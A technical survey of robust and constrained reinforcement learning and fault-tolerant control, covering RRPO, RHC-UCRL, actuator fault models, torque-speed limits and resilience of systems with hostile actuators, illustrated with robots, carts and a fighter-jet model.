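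The convergence theorem assumes that the Q-value estimates are accurate and that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, even under its worst model. After T rounds, the reward is within order 1/√T + c of the optimum, and the constraint violation is at most of the same order. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest difference in the probability of any event between two models in the set. More training reduces the 1/√T term but not c.

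For action overrides, c can be as large as α, since two adversaries can differ only in the steps they control. The proof multiplies c by 2ℓ/(1−γ)², where ℓ measures how strongly the frequency of visits to each state responds to a change in the model. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, this part of the tolerance is 2,000, while no policy's total reward can exceed 100. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for such a robot, although the algorithm may still work. Ma and colleagues compare RRPO with a method by Kitamura and colleagues that has no such residual error. For an error of ε, that method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO.

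In principle, RRPO can use any uncertainty set whose worst-case values can be computed, and the cost equation above gives these values for overrides. RRPO would need an adjustment, though, because it changes only the transitions and calculates rewards and costs from the action the agent chose, whereas an override also changes the immediate reward and cost. A designer could solve this by attaching the reward and cost to the next state.

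The experiments used a different uncertainty set, which contains every transition distribution within a certain Euclidean distance of the nominal one. The experiment closest to an override test used a 4-by-6 grid, where the agent trained without slips but could slip on any move during testing. It had to keep its expected cost from obstacles and the grid's edge below 0.2. CRPO learned the shortest path, while RRPO learned a longer one that stayed safe when the agent slipped. The slips were random, so this was a milder test than one with an adversary.

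Ma and colleagues tested RRPO in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Each step at a speed above 0.06 had a cost of 1. When they raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO had a much lower cost than ordinary CRPO. On HalfCheetah with an energy limit, a robust method without constraints got the highest reward but exceeded the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and got a higher reward than a robust Lagrangian method.

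### RHC-UCRL and its rectified penalty

RRPO needs a nominal model and a set of models around it. Ganguly and colleagues argue that such a set is a poor description of other decision-makers, such as drivers who react when a car tries to merge into their lane. In their model, the next state is

s′ = f(s, a, ā) + noise,

where ā is the adversary's action and f is unknown. Blended and added actions fit this form. Overrides don't fit it directly, because a coin decides between two different next states, whereas the noise here must have the same distribution for all actions.

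Their constraint requires a worst-case utility of at least b. In terms of cost, their algorithm, Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence RL (RHC-UCRL), looks for the policy that solves

max_π min_π̄ [ J_r(π, π̄) − λ [ J_c(π, π̄) − d ]₊ ],

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the rectified penalty. An ordinary Lagrangian gives the agent a bonus for a cost below d, which can make up for a low reward. The rectified version has no bonus, and λ is a fixed, large number.

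There is still only one adversary, so the penalty solves the original problem only approximately. In the single-decision example with λ = 100, an adversary that plays risky gives the agent a reward of 1, so it breaks the budget only if the resulting penalty is larger than 1. The agent can use this to raise q from 0.444 to 0.456, which gives a worst-case cost of 0.51. In this example, the worst-case cost exceeds the budget by 1/λ for λ above 10, so a larger λ reduces the excess.

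RHC-UCRL learns f from data and keeps a range of plausible predictions for each combination of state and actions. In every episode, it chooses the agent's policy under the most favourable dynamics within this range and the adversary's policy under the least favourable. Ganguly and colleagues call these imagined dynamics "hallucinated". It then runs both policies on the real system and uses the data to narrow the range. RHC-UCRL extends RH-UCRL, an unconstrained algorithm published by Curi, Bogunovic and Krause in 2021. Because the algorithm chooses both policies, training requires control over the adversary, which is possible in a simulator but not with real drivers in traffic.

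The theory makes several assumptions:

- the true dynamics lie within the predicted range with high probability
- the reward and utility functions are known
- the dynamics, both policies, the reward, the utility and the width of the predicted range change gradually with their inputs (Lipschitz continuity)

Under these assumptions, Ganguly and colleagues bound the total regret and the total violation over T episodes. They count only the amount by which each episode falls short, so a cost of 0.4 in one episode does not cancel a cost of 0.6 in the next. They let the penalty grow as λ = T^κ, with κ between 0 and ½. If we leave out the factors that describe how hard the dynamics are to learn, their proof gives

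regret: of order T^(½+κ),

violation: of order T^(1−κ).

The theorem gives √T for the violation, but one of its coefficients also grows with T, which makes the order higher. Increasing κ therefore favours the constraint over the reward. At κ = ¼, total regret and total violation both grow like T^¾, so halving their per-episode averages takes 16 times as many episodes.

The bounds as stated here omit large factors, including C^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C depends on how fast the dynamics, the predicted range and the policies can change. If all three rates are 1, C is about 6.9 and ten steps give a factor of about 255 million. The bounds show that the averages eventually shrink if the dynamics are easy enough to learn, but they are little help in estimating training times.

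The violation bound also covers only the adversary that the algorithm played, whereas the constraint has to hold against every adversary. In the single-decision example with λ = 100 and q = 0.45, that adversary chooses the safe action, so the measured cost is 0.405 and the algorithm records no violation. An adversary choosing the risky action could raise the cost to 0.505.

The agent's policies are also deterministic, so the regret compares the learner with the best deterministic policy, which may be much worse than the best randomised one. In the single-decision example, the best deterministic policy would be the one that never takes the risk and guarantees a reward of 0.

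Ganguly and colleagues tested a neural-network version on two small tasks, treating λ as a setting to tune. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the cost is the cart's distance from the centre, and the total is limited to 30. RHC-UCRL reached a reward close to the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onwards. In Pendulum, each step with the pendulum below a height of 0.7 adds 1 to the cost. RH-UCRL earned more reward than RHC-UCRL on this task, but only RHC-UCRL stayed within the cost limit.

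These tests show that the penalty works against the adversary used in them, but they provide little evidence about changed actions because the adversary altered velocities and angles directly instead of the motor commands. The only comparison was with an algorithm that ignores costs, so the tests don't show whether RHC-UCRL is better than other constrained methods. Ganguly and colleagues also don't report a test in which a new adversary tries to raise the cost of the finished policy. The theory's assumption of gradually changing policies doesn't apply to CartPole, which has only two actions.

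Bossens trained a constrained agent against a learned adversary in 2023, and other experiments from that year used action adversaries that maximise the cost. Because of this earlier work, it is hard to defend the general claim by Ganguly and colleagues that their paper is, to the best of their knowledge, the first on safety-constrained learning under explicit adversarial dynamics. Saying that earlier uncertainty sets cannot represent an adversary that reacts to the agent doesn't help either, because even in a fixed set the worst model depends on the policy. A PR-MDP is itself a robust MDP with such a set.

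RHC-UCRL may well be the first algorithm with bounds on both regret and violation in the narrower case of an adversary that acts through its own inputs in an unknown continuous system. Bossens derives gradients for the agent and the adversary but gives no bounds on either regret or violation. Bossens and Nitanda prove convergence rates, but their adversary chooses transition models from a given set.

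## Which actuator faults and torque limits do these models describe?

A guarantee against an action adversary extends to a broken motor only if the adversary could have produced the same torques. Checking this requires a description of what broken motors do. Engineers commonly write the input that reaches the machine as

u = clip(k a + b).

Here a is the command (scaled to lie between −1 and 1), k is the effectiveness, b is a bias, and the clip limits the result to the same range (saturation). *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (Stolte, 2021) surveys 172 publications on road vehicles. Some describe a fault with a gain and an added term, as this formula does, while others describe it as a reduced range of inputs. The two descriptions largely agree when the formula includes the clip, but most authors who add a bias leave the clip out and choose values that stay within the physical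 range.

### What goes wrong in an actuator

A motor with reduced effectiveness delivers the same fraction k of every command, where k is between 0 and 1. Ageing is a typical cause. The loss may also develop slowly, and *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) calls this an incipient fault.

After a power loss, k and b are both 0. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* that a joint without power moves freely and can't support the body, whereas a locked joint can't move but still carries weight.

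A stuck actuator holds a constant output c whatever the command, so k = 0 and b = c. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a stuck aileron or rudder as a deflection between −1 and 1 times its maximum. At either end of that range, the fault is a runaway to the limit. A pure bias leaves k at 1, but a bias can also occur with reduced effectiveness, as *Appointed-Time Fault-Tolerant Control for Flexible Hypersonic Vehicles with Unmeasurable States* (2025) assumes. A delay doesn't fit the formula with constant k and b, because the machine carries out an earlier command.

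Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, study an actuator that can produce any input within its full range. Their example is the Nauka module, whose thrusters misfired after it docked to the International Space Station. The station lost attitude control for 45 minutes, and other thrusters had to counteract Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

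If a controller can command more than the actuator's limit, the output depends on whether the gain comes before or after the clip. *Fault tolerant funnel control for uncertain linear systems* (2019) simulates an aircraft actuator that saturates at 1 and then loses half of its output, so its effective limit is 0.5. A command of 2 produces 0.5 in this model, but it would produce 1 if the gain came before the clip.

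### Torque limits depend on speed

Even a healthy motor can't deliver its full torque at every speed, because a spinning motor generates a voltage (the back-EMF) that opposes the supply. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, write the limit as

−V ≤ (R/K_t) τ + ω/K_v ≤ V,

where V is the supply voltage, R the winding resistance, τ the torque, ω the speed, and K_t and K_v are constants of the motor. The largest torque in the direction of motion is therefore

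τ_max(ω) = min( τ_peak, (K_t/R)(V − ω/K_v) ),

where τ_peak is a separate limit that protects the windings from heat. More torque is available for braking, since the back-EMF then adds to the supply.

Suppose the battery voltage would allow twice τ_peak at standstill. Let x be the motor's speed as a fraction of the speed at which its torque reaches zero at full voltage. The motor can then deliver up to min(1, 2(1−x)) times τ_peak, which is full torque up to x = 0.5 but only half of it at x = 0.75. If the voltage drops by 10%, the limit becomes min(1, 2(0.9−x)). The torque available at standstill doesn't change, so a test with the robot standing still would not reveal the weak battery, but at x = 0.75 the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.3 times τ_peak, a loss of 40%.

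Shin and colleagues trained a controller for a 45-kilogram quadruped without the voltage limit and then applied the limit in simulation. Below 3 metres per second nothing changed, because the controller never commanded a torque that the motors could not produce. From 4 metres per second, its average reward fell. With a controller trained under the limit, the real robot reached 6.5 metres per second.

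Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, add two effects that matter near top speed. A part of the voltage that produces no torque grows with speed and load, which lowers the limit further. The motor's iron also saturates magnetically, so a torque command τ yields only

τ (1 − c |τ| / τ_m),

with τ_m the maximum torque and c a constant fitted to measurements. This amounts to an effectiveness that falls as the command rises. In a comparison on their robot, the maximum speed was 11.0 metres per second without a torque-speed limit in training, 11.7 with a simplified limit and 12.4 with the refined one.

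Joint speed is part of the state, so a known torque-speed limit doesn't require an adversary. It belongs in the nominal model, where both teams put it. An adversary is needed only to represent what the designer doesn't know, such as the battery voltage on a given day.

### Clipping or a cost?

A designer could instead treat a torque limit as a cost, for example 1 for every step above the limit, and set a budget as in a constrained MDP. This would describe the voltage limit poorly, because a budget permits occasional excess and a motor can't exceed its voltage limit even once. The policy might learn to rely on torques that the real motor can't deliver.

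Shin and colleagues describe τ_peak as a recommended value, which a motor can exceed at the risk of burning its windings. Resistive heat grows with the square of the current and builds up over time, so a budget for it makes sense. Shin and colleagues clip the torque at both limits and subtract a small multiple of the squared torque from the reward, and Wu and colleagues use a similar penalty. A fixed penalty discourages large torques but doesn't keep their total below any particular value.

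If the penalty applies to the commanded torque, it also pushes the actor's commands back toward the permitted range. The critic doesn't do this, because commands of 1.2 and 1.5 have the same effect after clipping, so its slope is zero outside that range.

Measuring the cost as torque can hide a fault. If a motor's magnets have weakened so that it delivers half as much torque per ampere, it needs twice the current to produce the same torque and generates four times the heat, but the torque cost stays the same.

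### A weak motor is not a weak command

Many robot policies don't command torques at all. Their action is a target angle q̂ for each joint, which a feedback loop turns into a torque:

τ = K_p (q̂ − q) − K_d q̇,

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ its speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. Wu and colleagues apply the fault after this loop, so a weak motor delivers a fraction of τ. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, also scale the torque where the policy commands it directly. For their position-controlled walking robots, though, they scale the target's offset from a default angle.

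Scaling a motor's torque and scaling its target angle have very different effects. A knee with K_p = 50 newton-metres per radian, the value Shin and colleagues use, and a default angle of 0 needs a target of 0.5 radians to rest at 0.3 radians under a load of 10 newton-metres. If the motor loses half its strength, it delivers 5 newton-metres and the knee starts to sag. If the target is halved to 0.25 radians instead, the motor delivers −2.5 newton-metres and pushes the knee in the same direction as the load. At an effectiveness of 0, scaling the torque leaves the knee limp, whereas scaling the target makes a healthy motor hold the knee at its default angle.

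Zhang and colleagues' results for walking robots therefore concern only faulty targets. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) acknowledges the same restriction for a robotic hand.

An action adversary that shifts the target by δ changes the torque by K_p δ. To match a motor at half strength, it must shift the target by 0.1 radians when the loop commands 10 newton-metres and by 0.4 radians when it commands 40, so no single bound on the shift corresponds to a given k. The loop also runs faster than the policy. On the robot of Tao and colleagues, the policy acts 50 times a second and the motor controllers 1,000 times. A weak motor scales each of the 20 torques between two decisions by the same factor, which one shift of the target can't reproduce exactly. The action-robust models fit more closely when the policy outputs torques directly,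 as in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022).

### Which faults lie within the bounds?

Suppose, then, that the actions are torques between −1 and 1. Mixing executes (1−β)a + βā. To imitate a motor with effectiveness k, the adversary has to make this equal to ka, so it must play

ā = a (k − 1 + β) / β.

This stays between −1 and 1 for every command only if

1 − 2β ≤ k ≤ 1.

A mixing weight of β = 0.1 therefore covers motors down to 80% of their full strength. The highest value Tessler and colleagues tried, 0.2, covers them down to 60%. Covering a dead motor requires β = 0.5.

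Cutting the torque limit to m affects a full command most, reducing it by 1 − m. The adversary can change a full command by up to 2β, so β must be at least (1 − m)/2 to cover the fault. In the earlier example of a speed-dependent limit, β = 0.1 is enough up to 60% of the top speed, where m = 0.8.

A policy that never uses full torque is protected against larger losses of actuator effectiveness. At a command of 0.5, mixing with β = 0.1 can reduce the torque by 0.15, which covers an actuator that delivers as little as 70% of the commanded torque.

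An additive adversary can imitate reduced effectiveness by adding δ = −(1−k)a to the command a, which requires ε of at least 1 − k. It can imitate an actuator stuck at c by adding δ = c − a. *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019) describes a stuck sensor on a spacecraft in the same way. Since the magnitude of c − a can reach 1 + |c|, the perturbation may have to be larger than any command.

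The table gives the smallest bounds that cover each fault for all commands between −1 and 1.

| Fault of one motor | Delivered torque | Smallest β | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness k | ka | (1−k)/2 | 1−k |
| Torque limit cut to m | a, clipped at ±m | (1−m)/2 | 1−m |
| Power loss | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stuck at c | c | (1+\|c\|)/2 | 1+\|c\| |
| Runaway to the limit | 1 or −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias b | a + b, clipped at ±1 | 1 | \|b\| |
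| Delay of one step | previous command | 1 | largest change between successive commands |

Mixing is a reasonable model of weak motors but a poor model of motors that push too hard. It can weaken a strong command by almost 2β but can strengthen it only slightly. With β = 0.1, mixing can reproduce a bias of 0.05 only for commands up to 0.5 in the direction of the bias. At a command of 0.95, the biased motor delivers 1, while mixing reaches at most 0.955. The same problem arises with a delay when a controller reduces a full command, because the motor keeps applying the full command until the delay ends.

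These bounds hold for deterministic policies. If the policy randomises, a weak motor acts like an adversary that sees the random draw. In the squared-action game at β = 0.1, the coin flip guarantees 0.81 against mixing. With an 80% motor, which the table lists as covered by this β, it earns only 0.8² = 0.64.

A controller may still handle a fault outside the bounds, but it has no guarantee of doing so. Enlarging the bound to include a severe fault can be worse than leaving the fault out, because Tessler and colleagues use a single β for the whole action vector. At β = 0.5, the adversary can choose ā = −a on all joints and cancel every command. A designer preparing a 12-joint robot for one dead motor would therefore train it against 12 dead motors, and no policy could make the robot walk in that condition.

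### A broken motor stays broken

Replacement, as in a PR-MDP, describes a loose connector fairly well. The model covers this fault if the connector drops commands at random steps, independently and with a probability of at most α. A PR-MDP can't represent even a mild permanent fault, because it carries out the agent's exact command with probability 1 − α. A motor at 99% strength, for example, alters every nonzero command.

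Liu and colleagues list limited power range and actuator failures among the causes of overrides, but independent overrides can't represent a motor that has failed for good. If each step is overridden with probability α = 0.1, a policy that acts 50 times a second has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being overridden for a full second. Raising that chance to one half would require α = 0.986, and then the agent would hardly ever be in control.

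An override also replaces the commands to all joints. The adversary could copy the agent's commands for eleven joints and alter only the twelfth, but it usually does more harm by altering all of them. Training therefore prepares the policy for whole-body failures that last a fraction of a second, although in most real faults a single joint fails and stays failed.

The mixing and addition models include permanent faults, but a policy that also prepares for faults that change at every step may earn less than one designed only for permanent faults. Suppose a machine has two motors, one of them broken, and the controller picks one motor at each of 20 steps. The working motor earns 1 and the broken one 0. If an adversary can choose at each step which motor is broken, the controller can guarantee only 10 on average, by flipping a coin each time. If the same motor stays broken, a controller that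 remembers its first failure earns at least 19. A controller without memory still can't guarantee more than 10 on average.

In 2005, Iyengar distinguished between fixed adversaries and ones that can change over time. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) recounts his result that a changing adversary does no more harm than a fixed one if the policy has no memory, but that a policy with memory can do better against a fixed adversary.

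### Locked joints change the mechanism

A locked joint can't bend because the lock supplies whatever torque is needed to hold it in place. If a leg lands with a load of 60 newton-metres on a locked knee, the lock resists with 60. A knee motor limited to 40 can't produce that torque, so no action adversary that respects the motor's limit can reproduce the fault, even at β = 1.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Saving the Limping*, simulate a locked joint by overwriting its range of movement from a random moment until the end of the episode. On a real quadruped, they used a 3D-printed brace that fits only the calf joints. For the other joints, they clipped the position command before it reached the feedback loop, and they warn that this may behave differently from a real lock. With a loop gain of 50 newton-metres per radian, a load of 25 newton-metres moves a joint with a frozen command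 by half a radian, whereas a rigid brace hardly moves.

### Giving the fault a memory

One remedy is to make the fault part of the state. The full state becomes (s, f), where f describes the fault, and the transitions are

s′ ~ P_f(· | s, a), with f unchanged once the fault has begun.

*Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* specifies a fault f by the joints it affects, its type, its parameters and the step at which it starts. If the controller can observe f, the problem is an ordinary MDP. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the aircraft controllers receive f from a separate diagnosis system. Usually f is hidden, so the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the controller has to infer the fault from how the robot responds.

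*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) notes that one observation is often too little to identify a fault. Suppose a motor is either healthy or at half strength, and the controller measures the delivered torque with a standard error of 0.2. At a command of 0.8, a healthy motor delivers 0.8 and a weak one 0.4, so five measurements typically shift the odds toward the motor's true condition by a factor of about 22,000. At a command of 0.1, the two torques differ by only 0.05, and ten measurements typically shift the odds by a factor of about 1.4. A controller may therefore have to command more torque from a suspect motor to determine whether it is weak.

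Several groups have tried this formulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate each joint's effectiveness from the last ten steps. They maximise the average return over the faults they sample, so a rare but severe fault may have little effect on that average. *FT-WBC* (2026) estimates a fault probability for each of twelve leg joints. *CAPABLE* (2026) reports that Pham and colleagues trained a network with memory for permanent and intermittent faults in a robot arm. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), only the critic receives fault information, and only during training.

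For a worst-case guarantee, the adversary has to choose a fault at the start and keep it:

max_π min_f J_r(π, f), where π may use memory.

*Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) tests walking robots by searching for faults that multiply each joint's torque by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε that stays fixed over time. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) searches for faults during training. It greedily picks a harmful set of damaged joints, trains the policy on it for a number of episodes, and then searches again. For a fault that develops slowly, *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) lets the adversary change the parameters only a little per step. *Cutting Your Losses* (2019) lets the adversary choose the worst moment to stop the system, which would also suit a motor that fails once.

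When the fault is fixed, the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, so the usual recursion can't compute the worst case. A real motor's k, like a robot's mass, is the same in every posture. Grand-Clément calls an adversary stationary if it makes the same decisions at all times, but even a stationary adversary could weaken the knee in one posture and leave it healthy in another.

Separate bounds for each joint are easier to add. With

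u_i = (1−β_i) a_i + β_i ā_i for joint i,

the optimality equation keeps its form, and a designer can give a worn knee a larger weight than a new hip. Setting β_i = 1 for one actuator and 0 for the rest describes a loss of control authority over that actuator. The fixed factors in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* already differ from joint to joint, though they share one bound.

If the designer doesn't know which joints will fail, the adversary also has to choose the joints, and the number of cases grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated walker with six joints at four levels of damage, covering all 1,545 cases with at most three damaged joints. For a robot with twelve joints, eight of them damaged, there are about 32 million cases. They tested 256 of these, a sample that could easily miss the most harmful combination.

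## What can a controller still do after an actuator fails?

A machine with a hostile actuator can keep working if the other actuators can cancel it and still have some strength to spare. Suppose three equal motors drive a cart along a rail, and each adds a speed between −1 and 1 metre per second, for a top speed of 3. If one motor turns hostile and pushes backwards at full strength, the other two can still add 2 metres per second forwards, so the cart moves at 1. It then takes three seconds to reach a target 3 metres away instead of one. With only two motors, the healthy one needs its full strength to cancel the hostile one, so the controller can hold the cart still but can't move it to the target.

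Bouvier and Ornik extend this subtraction to machines with many actuators and state variables. After the loss of control authority, the state changes as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u contains the inputs that the controller still commands and w the hostile ones. Every component of both lies between −1 and 1. The matrices B and C describe how the inputs move the state, and Ax is the drift, the motion that occurs without any input. The cart has no drift, so A = 0.

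Let 𝒵 be the set of net pushes that the controller can produce whatever the hostile actuators do:

𝒵 = { z : for every w there is a u with Bu = z − Cw }.

𝒵 runs from −1 to 1 for the cart with three motors and contains only 0 for the cart with two. Hájek's 1974 theorem turns the game into an ordinary control problem. The controller can force the state to zero at time T against every hostile signal exactly when the simpler system ẋ = Ax + z, with z from 𝒵, can reach zero at time T. In the strategy the theorem gives, the controller plans z as if there were no opponent, then commands the u that makes Bu equal to z − Cw. Bouvier and Ornik extend the theorem to other targets.

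Without drift, the controller can reach every target exactly when 𝒵 contains a small ball around zero. With bᵢ and cⱼ for the columns of B and C, this means

Σᵢ |bᵢ·h| > Σⱼ |cⱼ·h| for every direction h.

The remaining actuators must together be stronger than the hostile ones in every direction, including directions that the current task doesn't need.

### How many spare actuators are enough?

Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, limit the inputs differently. They bound the energy of each side, which is the integral of its squared inputs over the whole run. The condition for reaching every target is then that BBᵀ − CCᵀ is positive definite, or

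Σᵢ (bᵢ·h)² > Σⱼ (cⱼ·h)² for every direction h.

The cart with three equal motors passes both tests, and the cart with two fails both. The tests give different results if the hostile motor is 1.5 times as strong as each of two healthy ones. With a limit at every moment, the healthy motors can overpower it, because their combined strength is 2 against 1.5. With an energy limit they can't, because they share one energy allowance and can't both use all of it. The comparison is then between squared strengths, which total 2 for the healthy motors and 2.25 for the hostile one. A motor's torque limit applies at every moment, so the first test is usually the relevant one. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, use that kind of limit because it is more common in applications, and they warn that most of the earlier conditions don't carry over directly.

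The choice also affects how many actuators a designer has to install. Under the energy limit, a machine with n state variables needs at least 2n + 1 actuators to survive the loss of any one of them, so a platform that moves in a plane (n = 2) needs at least five. Bouvier and Ornik show that one can rescale the actuator vectors so that their squared lengths add up to n, and that each squared length must then be below ½, which requires more than 2n actuators.

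Under limits that apply at every moment, four thrusters can be enough to overcome any one that turns hostile. Suppose four equal thrusters push along lines 45 degrees apart, and each can push either way. If one turns hostile, the two at 45 degrees to it can each oppose it with 0.71 of its force, for a total of 1.41 times its force. Three thrusters can't work, however strong they are. At right angles to the first thruster, only the second and third have any effect, and each would have to be stronger than the other in that direction to cancel it, which is impossible.

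Bouvier and colleagues measure the loss of speed by the quantitative resilience

r_q = smallest value, over all displacements, of T_N / T_M,

where T_N is the shortest time to the target before the fault and T_M is the shortest time afterwards against the worst hostile input. The cart with three motors has r_q = 1/3. A direct calculation would involve four nested optimisation problems, three of them over whole input signals. For driftless systems, Bouvier and colleagues reduce it to a single linear program. Their geometric argument places the worst direction along the line in which the hostile input pushes. For example, if a platform has three motors for east-west travel and two for north-south travel, losing an east-west motor triples the time for a trip east but leaves a trip north unchanged.

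### What drift adds

Whether the controller can bring a system back after a fault depends on the system's drift. Suppose the cart's motion follows ẋ = −x + u₁ + u₂ + w, so that a spring-like force pulls x back towards 0. After the fault, the net push is still at most 1. The controller can bring the cart back to 0 from any distance, but it can reach and hold only positions between −1 and 1, compared with −3 and 3 before the fault. If the motion instead follows ẋ = x + u₁ + u₂ + w, the drift carries the cart away from 0. The controller can then bring it back only from a distance below 1, because beyond that the drift is stronger than any net push available.

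Bouvier and Ornik give general conditions for the case where 𝒵 contains a ball around zero. The controller can return the state to zero from anywhere exactly when no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, and it can reach every target exactly when all the real parts are zero. Few real machines meet the second condition, so for most of them it is more useful to ask which states the controller can still reach.

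Drift also changes the delay. In the first example, a return from distance x₀ takes ln(1 + x₀/3) before the fault and ln(1 + x₀) afterwards. The fault doubles the return time from a distance of 3 and almost triples it from very near. From very far, the fault makes little relative difference because drift provides most of the speed.

For stable systems with several state variables, Bouvier and Ornik derive bounds on r_q. Their printed lower bound is the larger of two terms, but their argument supports only the smaller. In the example just given, the true value of r_q is 1/3, which is exactly what the smaller term gives. The printed formula instead gives r_q ≥ 1, which would mean no delay at all.

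The mistake doesn't seem to have affected their numerical example, whose figures are consistent with the smaller term. In a model of three offices, a worker takes over the door and window of one room while the controller tries to cool all three. Cooling then takes 110.5 seconds instead of 42.5, which is 2.6 times as long, and the bound guarantees that it takes at most about 6 times as long from any starting temperature. If someone takes over the central heating and air conditioning instead, cooling takes 4.7 times as long from the same start and at most 10 times as long from any other.

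### The controller sees the faulty input

These guarantees assume a sensor on every actuator, so u(t) can depend on w(t) but not on later values of w. This gives the controller a large advantage over the agent in an action-robust MDP. In a PR-MDP, the agent chooses its action before knowing whether an override will occur, and its action has no effect during an override. After a loss of control authority, however, the healthy actuators still respond to commands.

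The cart with three motors resembles an NR-MDP with β = 1/3, since its speed is three times the sum of ⅔ of the healthy motors' average command and ⅓ of the hostile motor's command, but the order of play differs. If the task is to stand still and the hostile motor pushes with 1, a controller that measures this push first can make each healthy motor push back with ½, and the cart doesn't move. An agent that has to commit first, 50 times a second, can't prevent the hostile motor from moving the cart by up to 2 centimetres in a step. It can correct the error at the next step, but the hostile motor can then cause another.

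A false sensor reading is worse than no reading. If the sensor shows a push of +1 while the motor pushes with −1, the controller adds −1 to cancel the reported push, and the cart moves at −2. The theory therefore fits a broken thruster with a working sensor better than an attacker who controls both.

For nonlinear machines, Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025), in *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority*, estimate how much more energy all the actuators use in total after a fault. Energy is again the integral of the squared inputs. Suppose the cart has to travel 1 metre in 2 seconds. Three healthy motors each run at 1/6 and together use about 0.17. If one motor pushes backwards at full strength, the other two must run at 0.75. They use 2.25 and the faulty motor uses 2, for a total of 4.25, about 25 times as much. So even when the healthy motors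 are strong enough to reach a target, the battery may not be able to supply the energy, or those motors may overheat.

Padmanabhan and Ornik approximate the energy from the average of each input, because exact solutions generally can't be found for nonlinear systems. They derive a bound for the loss of one actuator and test it on a simulated academic example, where it was not overly pessimistic. However, their definition allows the controlled inputs to depend on future hostile inputs as well as current ones. This suits a motor that has jammed at a known value, but a controller facing an opponent who chooses inputs during the run wouldn't know the future ones.

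### Staying inside an allowed set

A cart that is certain to reach its target may still hit something on the way. Bucić, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems*, therefore study a game that the controller loses if the state ever leaves an allowed set S. At each step, the adversary sets the actuators it controls. The controller sees this choice and sets the rest, and the state moves by the combined amount.

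If S is finite, a simple procedure solves the game.

1. Start with all the states in S.
2. Delete every state in which some choice by the adversary leaves the controller no move to a remaining state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

The controller can stay safe when starting from exactly the states that remain, and the computing time grows in proportion to the size of S. The controller needs no memory, because any move to a remaining state keeps it safe.

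Bucić and colleagues illustrate the game with a damaged vehicle on a three-by-three grid. The vehicle can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, but the adversary decides which of two groups of moves is available. Suppose the first group is north and east, and the second is south, west and staying put. If the adversary keeps choosing the first group, the vehicle eventually has to leave the grid. The procedure therefore deletes the north-east corner first, then the cells next to it, and eventually all nine. If the first group is instead east and west, and the second is north, south and staying put, the procedure deletes no cells, because the vehicle can move back and forth between two cells whenever the adversary picks the first group and stay still otherwise.

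Both versions of the vehicle have the same five moves, so safety depends on how the designer divides them among the actuators. The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of moves, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Bucić and colleagues derive conditions and an efficient algorithm for finding a good division. Their vehicle has no momentum, though. A real vehicle's state would have to include its speed, and the set of safe states would shrink near the edge, where a fast vehicle can't stop in time.

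Staying in the allowed set S is a stricter requirement than meeting the cost budget of a constrained MDP, which limits only the expected cost. A controller that wins the safety game keeps the system in S whatever the adversary does. In a PR-MDP, a policy can guarantee this only if it avoids every state in which some available action leads out of S, because the agent can't respond to an override.

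### The fighter jet

Bouvier and Ornik apply their reachability theory to ADMIRE, a model of a fighter jet, at Mach 0.3 and an altitude of 2,000 metres. The linear version has nine state variables. The other actuators can cancel the effect of any single actuator except the two that turn the engine's thrust sideways or up and down. Each of those has a larger effect on yaw or pitch than all the other actuators combined.

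Even where cancellation is possible, the jet isn't fully resilient, because its drift fails the eigenvalue conditions. The linear model is also valid only near one flight condition, so Bouvier and Ornik examine what the jet can do within 0.2 seconds of losing the right outboard elevon, a control surface on the wing. They compute a set of states that the jet can certainly reach and find that it can still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second (about 69 degrees per second) in either direction. If the jet must end at a roll angle of zero, this falls to about 0.42 radians per second.

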